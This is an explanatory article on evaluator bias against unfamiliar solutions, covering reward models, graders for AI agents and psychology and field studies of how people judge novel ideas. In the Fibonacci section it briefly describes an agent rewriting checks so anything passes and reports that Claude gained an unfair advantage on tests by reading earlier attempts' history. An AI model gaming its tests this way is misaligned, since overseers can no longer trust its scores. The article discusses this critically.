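# Evaluator bias against unfamiliar solutions in human and model judges

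## What evaluators do, and when a low mark for an unfamiliar solution is a bias

Evaluator bias against unfamiliar solutions is a systematic tendency to score a solution lower than equally good ones because it is very different from anything the evaluator has seen or expected. The evaluator may be a person, an AI model or a test program. Most of the older research concerns people. In laboratory experiments by Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo, for instance, people who felt uncertain showed a bias against creative ideas, which people generally claim to want. The bias now also matters to AI developers, who use scores to train and test their systems. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running code or changing records, tends to repeat whatever earned it high scores. If sound but unusual solutions score too low, training could teach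 the agent to avoid them.

### How scores train a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They introduce scores afterwards, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the classic method. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use a large collection of these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. The reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one.

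The usual formula for this comes from the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The reward model's predicted preference between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores, and training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This assumes that every answer has some hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. The formula has no separate term for a rater's bias towards familiar answers. Suppose raters compare familiar and unfamiliar answers of exactly equal quality and choose the familiar one 60% of the time. The best-fitting gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the familiar answer. The reward model therefore scores familiar answers as if they were better, at least where it can detect the features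 that make an answer familiar.

Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that answers with better-than-average scores become more probable and the others less so. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score as well. The quantity they maximise is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model),

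where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how heavily it counts. The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to please an imperfect reward model. It also makes it costly for the model to favour answers that the starting model found improbable, whatever the evaluator thought of them. So if a model's answers become narrower during training, the evaluator may not be the only cause. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty as their training runs grew longer.

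Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge instead. The judge receives written instructions, the prompt and the two answers, and returns a verdict. An early and influential set of instructions, which Lambert reprints, tells the judge to weigh creativity along with accuracy and depth, and warns it against being swayed by the order or length of the answers. It has no such warning about unfamiliar answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while data from model judges has low noise and high bias. This is a practitioner's generalisation, and human raters still have biases. Lambert says they reward flattery, long answers and certain formatting habits too much, and he warns that such biases pass easily to the final model.

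A test program can score answers to mathematics and programming problems. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number (the series starts 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it). The test program runs the function on three inputs and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55. In a common setup, the score is 1 if every check passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit.

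Agents need more elaborate marking, because an agent may take dozens of steps and leave files or database entries behind. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term "grader" for the logic that scores an attempt, which can be code, a model or a person. A grader can assess the transcript, which is the full record of the attempt, or the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. The two can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation. The guide describes code graders as fast, cheap and objective, but brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. It advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers did not anticipate.

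### Typicality as a measure of the familiar

To study bias against unfamiliar solutions, researchers need to measure how unfamiliar a solution is. They can do this with a language model when the solution is written as text.

The model reads a text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, given the tokens so far. The probability of the whole text is the product of these:

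P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.1, the product of the three. Replacing the middle token with a surprising one of probability 0.01 cuts the product by a factor of 40, to 0.0025. Over a long text these products become too small to handle, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. They often divide the sum by the number of tokens, since otherwise almost any long text would seem less typical than a short one.

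This works as a measure of typicality because training adjusted the model's parameters to make an enormous collection of human writing as probable as possible, so a text that resembles much of that collection gets a high probability. The measure needs a model trained only to predict text. Once developers have trained a model on scores, its probabilities also reflect the preferences of whoever gave the scores, and using them to study those preferences would be circular.

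It is still a rough measure. A familiar idea in odd wording can get a low probability, and a new idea in conventional prose can get a high one. Mistakes are often improbable too, because most people get common facts right, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A rater who prefers typical text may therefore be preferring correct text, so testing for typicality bias in preference data requires comparing texts that are equally correct. An idea that is common in a language model's training data may also be new to a particular rater.

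*Recognizing, evaluating, and selecting new ideas* (Deichmann, Cattani and Ferriani, 2024), the introduction to a collection of research papers, describes a study of a related measure by Just and colleagues, published in that collection. They used three language models to score the novelty of ideas that a company had gathered from the public. The scores were based on the similarity between texts, not their probability. All three sets of scores correlated with experts' ratings of novelty, but they also shifted with the length of the text and the set of ideas used for comparison, neither of which has anything to do with how new an idea is.

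### Unfamiliar, novel, creative, wrong, forbidden

Loose talk about creativity runs several things together, and the Fibonacci task is small enough to pull them apart.

The answer in Lambert's example is the standard textbook function, which calls itself to get the two previous Fibonacci numbers and adds them. It is familiar and correct but slow. Computing the tenth number takes 177 calls, and the thirtieth takes about 2.7 million. An agent might instead write a function that repeatedly squares a small table of numbers and reads the answer from one corner, which is also correct and far faster for large n. An evaluator who has only seen the textbook version will find this solution unfamiliar, but it is not novel, because mathematicians have long known the method.

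A novel solution is one that nobody has produced before, and a creative solution is both novel and useful. If an agent invented a method that was slower and harder to read than the textbook one, the method would be novel but not creative. Deichmann and colleagues point out that scholars disagree on what novelty means and how to recognise it, so "unfamiliar" is the safer word for most purposes. It means that a particular evaluator doesn't know the solution, which one can check without knowing everything that has ever been tried.

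A third function might use a closed formula that raises the golden ratio (about 1.618) to the nth power, divides by the square root of 5 and rounds. It looks clever and passes all three checks, so the test program gives it full marks. But it starts giving wrong answers a little past n = 70, because ordinary computer arithmetic carries only about sixteen digits.

Last, an agent could rewrite the checks so that anything passes. Unless the task permits this, the solution is forbidden, however unexpected it is. Real cases are often less blatant. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the saved history of earlier attempts, and its guide recommends that designers make graders resistant to such shortcuts.

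Legitimate ingenuity, meaning an unexpected solution that achieves what the task asked for by permitted means, is worth protecting. The repeated-squaring function is an example. A grader that also searched the code for a function calling itself would fail it, even though the task didn't require recursion. That would be a false rejection, a correct and permitted solution scored as a failure. Ordinary solutions can be falsely rejected too. Anthropic describes a benchmark whose grader expected 96.124991… and penalised the answer 96.12. That fault in the grader had nothing to do with ingenuity, so false rejections need to be sorted by cause before their count can serve as evidence of a bias against unfamiliar solutions.

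### Three claims

The worry about AI agents bundles together three claims, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for all of them.

The claim about scoring is that evaluators give unfamiliar solutions lower scores than familiar ones of equal quality. Testing this requires an independent measure of quality, such as an answer key, because the evaluator's own judgment may be biased.

A model trained on such scores may acquire the same bias against unfamiliar solutions and produce fewer of them. This is plausible because reward models learn to predict evaluators' choices, and models have picked up evaluators' preferences for flattery and long answers in this way. But it won't necessarily happen, since the bias may be small compared with real differences in quality, or the reward model may not learn it.

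The claim about loss is that training removes some legitimate ingenuity. A model can become more uniform by losing only errors and eccentric phrasing, so demonstrating a real loss requires evidence that the model could produce good, permitted, unfamiliar solutions before training and produced them less often afterward.

The claim about loss could be true even if the strict claim about scoring were false. An evaluator with no prejudice can still give good unfamiliar work a lower score for arithmetic reasons.

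### When a low mark is justified

Suppose the true quality of solutions averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of them fall between 40 and 60. The evaluator sees only a reading, which is the true quality plus random error. The error has a standard deviation of 5 for familiar work and 15 for unfamiliar work, which is harder to assess. Assume for now that familiar and unfamiliar work are equally good on average, and that quality and error both follow the normal bell curve.

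What should the evaluator conclude from a reading of 70? Some of that high reading is probably luck, and the noisier the reading, the larger the share of luck. The best estimate pulls the reading back towards the average:

best estimate = 50 + w × (reading − 50),

where w is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of true quality plus the variance of the error. (Variance is the standard deviation squared.) For familiar work, w = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. For unfamiliar work, w = 100 / (100 + 225), or about 0.31. A reading of 70 therefore gives a best estimate of 66 for the familiar solution and 56 for the unfamiliar one.

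With a pass mark of 60, the familiar solution passes and the unfamiliar one fails on the same reading. This discount is justified and involves no prejudice. A solution whose true quality is 70 passes about 93% of the time if it is familiar and about 20% of the time if it is unfamiliar. Over all solutions, about 13% of the familiar ones and under 4% of the unfamiliar ones pass, though the two groups are equally good. A gap in pass rates on its own therefore does not prove bias, even when average quality has been shown to be the same.

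For a reading of 30, the best estimate is higher for an unfamiliar solution (44) than for a familiar one (34), since a very poor reading of something hard to assess is also partly luck. The discount therefore lowers the scores of good unfamiliar work and raises those of bad unfamiliar work, whereas a bias lowers the scores of unfamiliar work of every quality relative to what a well-calibrated evaluator would give. To tell the two apart, a study needs bad and middling solutions along with good ones, because prejudiced and careful evaluators both mark down good unfamiliar solutions. Solutions of average quality are the most informative, because without bias their mean score should be the same whether or not they are familiar.

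More information also helps to separate them. If the evaluator gets three independent readings of the unfamiliar solution and they average 70, the error shrinks, w rises to about 0.57, and the best estimate becomes 61, which passes. A flat deduction for strangeness would stay the same size however many readings the evaluator got.

All of this assumed that unfamiliar work is as good on average as familiar work, which may well be false. Deichmann and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the organisation theorist James March, write that unconventional combinations more often turn out negligible or harmful than transformative. They add that new ideas can require costly changes from whoever adopts them, and evaluators may be right to count that in the score. Famous stories of good ideas being rejected, such as Hewlett-Packard turning down Steve Wozniak's personal computer five times, suffer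 from survivor bias because people retell the rejected ideas that later succeeded and forget the far larger number that went nowhere.

So suppose the evaluator expects unfamiliar work to average 40 instead of 50, with everything else unchanged. The estimates now pull towards 40:

| Reading | Familiar | Unfamiliar, expected average 50 | Unfamiliar, expected average 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 | 56 | 49 |
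| 50 | 50 | 50 | 43 |
| 30 | 34 | 44 | 37 |

Every unfamiliar solution loses about 7 points compared with the middle column. If unfamiliar work really does average 40, that loss is justified, even though an individual unfamiliar solution of quality 50 is marked down because similar work is usually worse. If unfamiliar work in fact averages 50, the evaluator is biased, and its mistaken belief lowers the score of every unfamiliar solution by 7 points. The scores are identical in the two cases, so studying the evaluator's behaviour cannot settle which one it is. That takes a measurement of how good unfamiliar work actually is in the field in question, which is hard to get because rejected work is seldom reassessed.

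Among solutions that barely passed, we can compare how good the familiar and unfamiliar ones later turned out to be. This partly avoids the difficulty, because it needs only the work that passed. If the evaluator is well calibrated, both groups should average about 60, whatever the average of unfamiliar work as a whole. If the evaluator wrongly expects unfamiliar work to average 40, the unfamiliar solutions that barely passed will average about 67, because they had to be better to get the same mark. The comparison is cleanest where passing does not itself change the result, as with a piece of code. It is less clean for research grants, because a grant also helps the project that wins it.

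## Laboratory experiments on people judging new ideas

Laboratory experiments don't track how ideas turn out, so they can't be used to compare the outcomes of solutions that barely passed. They do give experimenters control, who can put some evaluators in a different frame of mind from others, or show some of them an idea beforehand, and see whether the scores change. The experiments have limited realism because most of the evaluators are students and most of the ideas are a few sentences long.

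*The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2010; published in *Psychological Science* in 2012) reports the best-known experiments, a pair designed to help explain why companies and scientific institutions call creativity an important goal but routinely reject creative ideas, and why teachers who praise creative thinking dislike the pupils who show it. The researchers' explanation was that the more novel an idea is, the less sure anyone can be that it will work, and people find uncertainty unpleasant. They predicted that the unpleasant side of novelty would come to mind more easily when people already felt uncertain. Because people expect one another to praise creativity, they may not admit to this bias or even know they have it, so the researchers needed an indirect measure.

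### An attitude people may not admit to

The Implicit Association Test measures how fast people sort words that appear on a screen into four categories. Participants have only two keys, one for each hand, so each key serves two categories. In one round, creativity words such as "novel" and "inventive" share a key with bad words such as "vomit" and "poison", while practicality words share the other key with good words such as "cake" and "sunshine". In another round, the pairings swap. Researchers assume that someone who links creativity with good things will sort faster when those two share a key.

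The score, called D, is roughly the difference between a person's average response times in the two kinds of round, divided by the standard deviation of their response times. In these experiments, a positive D means the person was slower when creativity shared a key with good words, which counts as a bias against creativity relative to practicality. For example, someone who averages 845 milliseconds when creativity is paired with good words and 800 when it is paired with bad words, with a standard deviation of 300, has a D of 45/300, or 0.15.

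In the first experiment, Mueller and colleagues told 28 people that they might receive extra money through a random lottery. They did not mention extra money to the other 45. A pilot with 82 people had confirmed that the lottery made people feel more uncertain. All 73 participants then took the test and also openly rated creativity words and practicality words on a 7-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive.

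In their open ratings, people liked creativity (5.37) and practicality (5.43) about equally, and the lottery made no detectable difference. The groups did differ on the implicit test, where the lottery group averaged 0.15, a slight lean against creativity, and the other group averaged −0.23, a lean in its favour. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand experiments. The score of the group without the lottery fits Mueller's report in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is There A Hidden Bias Against Creativity?* that students the researchers had checked beforehand had overwhelmingly positive associations with creativity.

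This result is tentative. With 73 people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.13 to about 0.63, a range that runs from a small effect to a large one. The lottery introduced the prospect of money as well as uncertainty, and that prospect might itself make practical things more appealing. A third group with a guaranteed bonus would have helped to separate the two effects. The test only compares creativity with practicality, so a shift in the score may mean that people came to like practicality more without liking creativity less. Psychologists also disagree about the Implicit Association Test itself, especially about how well people's scores predict their behavior.

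### One right answer and a running shoe

In the second experiment, Mueller and colleagues had 140 undergraduates write an essay. Half argued that every problem has more than one correct solution, and half argued that every problem has only one. The researchers expected the second essay to make students less tolerant of uncertainty. The students then took the same two attitude tests and rated the creativity of a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, which would cool the foot and reduce blisters. A separate group of 36 students had already rated the shoe as highly creative (5.82 out of 7) and highly practical (5.85).

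The two groups' stated attitudes again looked the same. On the implicit test, the "only one correct solution" group averaged 0.07 and the other group −0.16. The first group also rated the shoe less creative (5.06 against 5.76). The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect for a short essay.

The gap is harder to interpret. The students rated how creative the shoe was but did not have to accept or reject it, and both groups rated it well above the midpoint of the scale. A low creativity rating doesn't necessarily mean a low opinion of the shoe, because a student who thought it resembled shoes they had already seen would also give one. The experiment also had no ordinary shoe for comparison. If writing the "one correct solution" essay simply made students less willing to give high marks, an ordinary shoe might have lost just as much. The experiment varied the evaluators'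 state of mind and kept the idea the same, so it can show that ratings depend on that state of mind, but not that an unfamiliar idea does worse than an equally good familiar one.

The evidence that implicit bias caused the lower ratings is weaker than the evidence that ratings fell. Mueller and colleagues estimated the essay's effect on ratings with and without holding the implicit score constant. If the bias explained all of the effect, the effect would have vanished when the score was held constant. It shrank from −0.64 to −0.56, so the bias accounts for about an eighth of it. That share is statistically distinguishable from zero, and they call the result partial mediation, but they did not measure whatever produced the rest.

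The evidence that uncertainty itself causes the bias is even weaker. The students also reported how uncertain they felt about the idea, and the "only one correct solution" group felt more uncertain (4.36 against 3.87). But among all the students, those who felt more uncertain did not rate the shoe lower (correlation −0.01) or show more implicit bias (correlation −0.13, slightly opposite to the predicted direction). A three-question scale is imprecise and could have missed a weak relationship, but if felt uncertainty were the main cause, some correlation should have appeared.

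### Fear in place of a lottery

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment, using the same procedure. This is a real gap because the finding is widely cited and the samples were 73 and 140. A later study found a hidden aversion to creative people as well as to creativity, according to the trade publication NAB Amplify, but Goncalo, who led it, was one of the original researchers.

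The closest thing to a replication comes from South Korea. In *Why Reject Creative Ideas?*, Lee, Chang and Choi (2017) used film clips to make 192 students feel fear, anger or happiness. The fear group watched a frightened girl in *Paranormal Activity 3*, the anger group watched a news report about child abuse at a daycare centre, and the happiness group watched a wedding scene from *About Time*. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but fear comes with uncertainty, while angry people tend to feel sure of what is going on. Fear and anger should therefore have had similar effects if unpleasantness caused the bias, but anger should have looked more like happiness if uncertainty did.

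The angry students' results were similar to the happy students'. The frightened students had a higher implicit bias against creativity than either group, though the explicit ratings again showed no clear difference. The frightened students also rated two ideas about half a standard deviation less creative than the other groups did. One idea was for self-driving cars that communicate to improve traffic, and the other was for roads that generate electricity from footsteps.

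The same doubts apply here. The outcome was again a rating of creativity, with no ordinary ideas for comparison. There was also no neutral clip, so fear may have lowered the ratings, or anger and happiness may both have raised them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how uncertain participants felt. Holding implicit bias constant reduced the effect of fear from −0.21 to −0.13, so implicit bias accounts for roughly two fifths of the effect, more than in the American experiment. Lee and colleagues call this full mediation because the remaining effect was not statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.066 was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

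The table compares the implicit scores from the three experiments, which show a pattern that the papers' titles obscure. The last column gives a rough 95% range for each group's true average, calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes.

| Experiment | Group | People | Average D | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Possible extra money | 28 | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
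| Lottery | No mention of money | 45 | −0.23 | −0.37 to −0.09 |
| Essay | Only one correct solution | 70 | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.17 |
| Essay | More than one | 70 | −0.16 | −0.27 to −0.05 |
| Film clip | Fear | 65 | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| Film clip | Anger | 66 | −0.15 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| Film clip | Happiness | 61 | −0.20 | −0.32 to −0.08 |

All four comparison groups clearly leaned towards creativity. None of the three uncertain or frightened groups clearly leaned against it on its own. The pooled average of those three groups is about 0.08, which is just distinguishable from zero, and zero is slightly arbitrary because it depends on which words the researchers chose. It is therefore safer to say that uncertainty removed a preference for creativity. There is very little evidence for the stronger claim that uncertain people associate creativity with vomit and poison.

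### Raters who miss originality

None of the three ideas in these experiments had a correct mark for creativity, so we can see that the marks changed but not which were right. An earlier experiment, *Idea evaluation* (Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford, 2007), tried to supply a correct mark. It asked 181 undergraduates to play a manager at an advertising agency judging the work of six teams. The students read a long email exchange from each team about a campaign for a health club or a spring-break holiday, then rated the originality of the team's idea from 1 to 5. A psychologist had written the ideas to have low, medium or high originality, with target scores of 1.5, 3 and 4.5. A panel of three other psychologists rated them close to those targets, with average scores of 1.2, 3.3 and 4.7.

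The students missed the target by 1.23 points on average for the highly original ideas, 0.83 for the middling ones and 0.91 for the unoriginal ones. For the highly original ideas, they mostly erred by scoring too low.

Some of that underestimation is an artefact of the scale. A rater can overshoot a target of 4.5 by only half a point but undershoot it by three and a half, so careless rating looks like underestimation. Raters had more room to overshoot on the unoriginal ideas, but the error there was about a third of a point smaller, so carelessness can't easily explain all of the underestimation.

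It is also possible that the students were right. Licuanan and colleagues print one exchange that they wrote to be highly original. In it, the team wants to offer a discount to health-club members who bring a friend and gift certificates to people who recruit others. One member says a similar deal worked on him at his old club. A student who gave that campaign a 3 for originality might have judged it accurately, in which case the error was in the target score.

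### Seeing the same idea twice

A cleaner way to test for bias against the unfamiliar is to change only how familiar an idea is. Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch (2023), in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?*, did this with ideas about bicycles. They developed twelve ideas, had 103 students rate them, adjusted them until their overall ratings were similar, and kept four. In the main experiment, 283 students each saw one idea on a screen, with no task to do. After a few minutes of distraction (marking green spots on a picture, anagrams and mental arithmetic), each student rated either the same idea or a different one on a 7-point scale.

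Students who had already seen the idea rated it 0.44 points higher on average. Because the researchers assigned people at random and compared ratings of the same idea, a difference in quality can't explain the gap. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that evaluators mark down unfamiliar solutions of equal quality. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a 95% range of roughly 0.07 to 0.80.

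Greul and colleagues interpret this as a case of the mere exposure effect, the well-established finding that people come to like things more after encountering them. They offer three reasons why it might happen with ideas. A familiar idea is easier to take in, and people may mistake that ease for quality. It may also feel less uncertain, or people may assume that an idea they keep seeing is popular. Greul and colleagues did not test which of these reasons explains the effect.

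Better understanding, rather than bias, could also explain the result. Someone who reads an idea twice understands it better, and a careful evaluator's estimate should change as they learn more. As the arithmetic in the previous section showed, extra information should raise the mark of a good idea, lower that of a bad one and leave that of an average one unchanged. If students thought the bicycle ideas were better than they would normally expect from such a list, a second reading could legitimately have raised their ratings. Repeating the experiment with deliberately poor ideas would distinguish between the two explanations, because a careful evaluator would mark them lower the second time, while the mere exposure effect would still raise their marks.

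The same researchers also studied 210 engineers and marketing staff at a large car manufacturer. Each employee rated ten ideas and said how familiar they were. Each extra point of familiarity on a 5-point scale went with a rating about 0.2 points higher, even after the analysis accounted for differences between employees and between ideas. But employees might call an idea familiar because it is close to their own work, where they are best placed to see its value. When the employees rated one of the ideas a second time, its average rose from 2.59 to 3.57. Greul and colleagues say they can't tell what caused the increase because they had no control group.

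Glimpsing an idea a few minutes before judging it makes it only slightly familiar. The difference in familiarity between a textbook method and one the evaluator has never seen is much larger, and the experiment can't show whether the effect grows with that difference. In the car company, the benefit of familiarity levelled off as familiarity increased but stayed positive throughout.

### Choosing which ideas to back

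People might judge ideas differently when they have to choose between them instead of only rating them. Blair and Mumford (2007) designed an experiment around such choices in *Errors in Idea Evaluation*. They had 210 undergraduates write ideas for projects that a charitable foundation might fund. Four doctoral students scored the ideas on twelve attributes, including originality, risk, ease of understanding and fit with social norms. The researchers then arranged 144 of the ideas into 72 pairs, each with one idea that scored high on a particular attribute and one that scored low on it. A second group of 165 undergraduates picked the better idea in each pair and then recommended ideas for funding. The researchers told this group that the foundation wanted to expand in new and useful directions, which openly encouraged them to favour novelty.

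Blair and Mumford calculated how often students chose ideas with each attribute. The average across attributes was 48%. Students chose ideas that fitted social norms most often, at 57%, while they chose original ideas 40% of the time and risky ones 41%. Oddly, they chose completely described ideas least often, at 33%, and liked ideas that were complex to implement. The researchers suggest that fully described ideas looked too obvious and that complexity gave people a reason to spend money.

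The researchers describe an "undeniable disdain" for risky and original ideas, but a preference for other ideas is a bias only if the original ones were as good. Although all the ideas scored above the midpoint for usefulness, they could still have differed widely on it. A bigger problem is that the researchers chose the comparison ideas for their high scores on other attributes. A student who passed over an original idea may well have chosen one that was easier to carry out or that helped more people. The experiment shows what these students valued when originality competed with other merits.

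Blair and Mumford gave some students twenty minutes and others as long as they liked, expecting the hurried ones to avoid demanding ideas. When recommending ideas for funding, students without a deadline chose original ideas about 30% less often than the average for all the attributes. This gap disappeared among students with a deadline. In the paired choices, the deadline made little difference, and if anything it made students choose original ideas less often. The researchers argue that people deliberately screen out original ideas by checking them against criteria, and that hurried people skip the check.

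Two experiments on choosing by intuition gave similar results. According to the University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas* (2020), people who chose ideas by intuition picked more original ones than people who thought the choice through, and the ideas were equally useful. The people who thought it through did no better than chance, picking ideas about as creative as the average idea in the pool. That isn't a bias against creative ideas, because a biased evaluator would choose them less often than chance.

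People don't seem to be any better at choosing among their own ideas. In *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe note that people who produce more ideas when brainstorming also produce more good ones, but don't select better ones. They concluded from several experiments in *After the brainstorm* (2009) that what matters is the criteria people use for selecting. Their 2010 paper found that people who have to select the best idea choose something solid that looks useful and feasible, according to Hattori, Yamakawa and Miwa (2024) in *Moderating Effect of Novelty Seeking Trait on the Usefulness Undervaluation Bias*. It's hard to call that a mistake when they are told only to pick the "best". Dean (2026), in *Why The Ideas We Overlook Are Often The Most Creative*, describes work by the organisational researcher Justin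 Berg suggesting that when people rank their own early ideas, the most promising one is often not first but elsewhere in the top half of the list. Berg explains this by saying that early ideas are too abstract for their potential to show.

People may see that an idea is original but doubt that it is useful. Hattori and colleagues call this the usefulness undervaluation bias and tested it by asking 211 people in Japan to rate 18 stationery products for novelty and usefulness. People rated the more novel products as less useful, though this relationship was slightly weaker among those who enjoy new experiences. But the researchers had deliberately included some products that were novel and not very useful, and others that were useful and already on sale. That selection alone would produce a negative relationship, even without bias. To detect undervaluation, they would also need to know how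 useful each product really is, and they had only the raters' opinions.

Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Benedek and colleagues, which Hattori and colleagues summarise. People sorted ideas into creative, merely novel and merely useful. When they misjudged an idea that earlier judges had classed as creative, they most often called it merely novel, missing its usefulness. If the earlier judges were right, this is the kind of mistake the theory predicts.

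Some experiments find no bias against new ideas. In *Linking the Divergent and Convergent Processes of Collaborative Creativity*, people working in groups voted on ideas as the group produced them, and the odds of getting a vote were about 1.8 times as high for novel ideas as for the rest. Groups of experts favoured novel ideas less strongly, voting for 31% of them compared with 38% to 40% in the other groups. The votes show a real preference for novelty, though people may have been generous because a vote during a brainstorm commits them to nothing.

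### Disagreement mistaken for a bad sign

Unfamiliar ideas could lose out even if no individual judge marked them down, because of how the judges' opinions are combined.

*The fate of novel ideas* (2024), a University of Utah news release, describes five studies of how people judge new ideas, by Wayne Johnson of the University of Utah and Devon Proudfoot of Cornell. One used 1,088 business pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Erman's *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial* gives the sample sizes. First, 1,927 online participants rated how unusual, unique or unfamiliar the pitches were. Then 1,000 other people judged the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel pitches, and they disagreed much more about the novel ones. People also disagreed more about novel films in 523 audience evaluations of films that had premiered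 at the Sundance festival. Many in that audience are critics or work in the industry, so expertise doesn't remove the disagreement. According to Nautilus' *Why we reject new ideas*, the other studies used abstract art, unusual sandwiches and people's willingness to invest in novel ideas.

People disagree more about new things because they judge familiar ones against roughly the same reference points, but have to judge new ones by their own knowledge and tastes, which differ. Johnson gives an example from his time with the US Army in Afghanistan, when he proposed that soldiers get out of their armoured vehicles and search the roads for buried bombs by eye. Some colleagues called the idea brilliant, and others told him he wouldn't survive two weeks. He says the doubters were thinking of Iraq, where soldiers could find the bombs with machinery. The tactic worked. The example shows why people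 can disagree about a new idea, but it is a success story told by its inventor, so it doesn't show how often doubters are wrong.

Johnson told the University of Utah that people interpret mixed reviews as a bad sign and withdraw their support, without realising that a new idea should be expected to get mixed reviews. Swift likewise reports in *We already knew there's a bias against creativity* that people who saw disagreement about an idea's usefulness were less willing to invest in it.

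This is a different mechanism from a dislike of novelty, and a small calculation shows how different. Five reviewers each score two ideas out of 10. Both ideas deserve a 6 and get a 6 on average, but scores for the familiar idea have a standard deviation of 1 and scores for the unfamiliar one have a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow the normal bell curve, the results depend on the rule for combining them:

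| Rule | Familiar idea passes | Unfamiliar idea passes |
|---|---|---|
| All five reviewers must give at least 5 | 42% | 16% |
| At least one reviewer must give 8 or more | 11% | 58% |

The unfamiliar idea does badly under the first rule but very well under the second, even though no reviewer is prejudiced and the two ideas have the same average score. Under a rule that compared the average with a pass mark of 6, they would do about equally well. A bias against novelty would lower the unfamiliar idea's scores under every rule, so an experimenter can distinguish bias from a wider spread of scores by looking at the average. Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and a colleague made the same distinction for grant reviewers in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, noting that unfamiliarity might widen the spread of scores without moving the average.

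Treating disagreement as risk is sometimes reasonable. When reviewers disagree, their average is a less reliable estimate of an idea's value, so a careful evaluator should discount a high average, though not a middling one. But someone who can make many small bets, such as an investor who can lose only the stake but might gain many times that amount, has good reason to welcome ideas that some people love and others hate. Johnson and Proudfoot's results show that people react to disagreement, but how much of that reaction is excessive would depend on what the ideas were later worth.

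### When the raters may be right

All of this assumes that the low marks are a problem. The main evidence against this comes from *The Originality Ostrich Effect*, a preprint that reports several studies with 7,940 people in total, far more than any of the experiments on uncertainty. These studies looked at the people who come up with ideas. Some of them aimed for novelty and expected this to give them better ideas, but other people rated the results as worse. The studies were incentive-compatible, meaning that participants had something to gain from answering or performing as well as they could.

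The raters may have marked the ideas down because they were biased against novelty. A simpler explanation is that the ideas were worse, since someone who concentrates on being original has less attention left for whether the idea works or whether anyone wants it. The studies can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure quality only by other people's ratings. They do show that creators' confidence in their novel ideas is a poor guide to how others will receive them.

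An earlier result makes it more believable that evaluators are justified in giving attempts at creativity lower marks. Brucks and Huang (2018) studied contests in which companies ask consumers for ideas, and found that people produced fewer novel ideas when explicitly asked for creative ones. They counted an idea as novel if raters scored it above average for novelty. Raters' dislike of novelty can't easily explain this result, because they were scoring the ideas' novelty, not their value. It seems that trying to be creative can make people less so. An evaluator who had seen many such attempts would have good reason to expect less from the next one.

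## Field studies of grant panels, journals and companies

Field studies show whether the bias persists among grant reviewers, journal editors and managers, who know their fields and decide which projects go ahead. A student rating a running shoe in an experiment, by contrast, risks nothing by getting it wrong. Field studies give researchers less control, because they can't send reviewers the same grant proposal in a familiar and an unfamiliar version. Instead, they have to measure how novel each real proposal is and account for everything else that makes it better or worse.

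### Measuring novelty from keywords and citations

In most field studies, researchers calculate novelty from written records rather than relying on reviewers' opinions, since reviewers' judgment is what they are studying. They treat new work as a combination of existing pieces of knowledge and count rare combinations as novel.

In the grant experiment in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, a professional librarian tagged each proposal with standard subject terms, about twelve on average. The terms came from the US National Library of Medicine's list for indexing medical papers, which had 26,579 terms at the time. The researchers calculated what share of a proposal's possible pairs of terms (66 pairs for twelve terms) had never occurred together in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and ranked the proposals by that share.

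Studies of journals tend to use reference lists. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, looked at which journals a paper cites side by side. For each pair of journals they compared the number of times that papers cited both in a given year with the number they would expect if citations were shuffled at random, keeping each journal's total the same:

z = (actual number − average number after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling.

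If shuffling gives two journals 100 joint citations on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the real number is 20, then z is −8 and the pairing is very unusual. A reference list produces one z for every pair of journals in it. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured a paper's novelty by the 10th percentile of these scores, which is close to its oddest pairings, and its conventionality by the median. A paper can be high in both if most of its pairings are ordinary and a few are strange.

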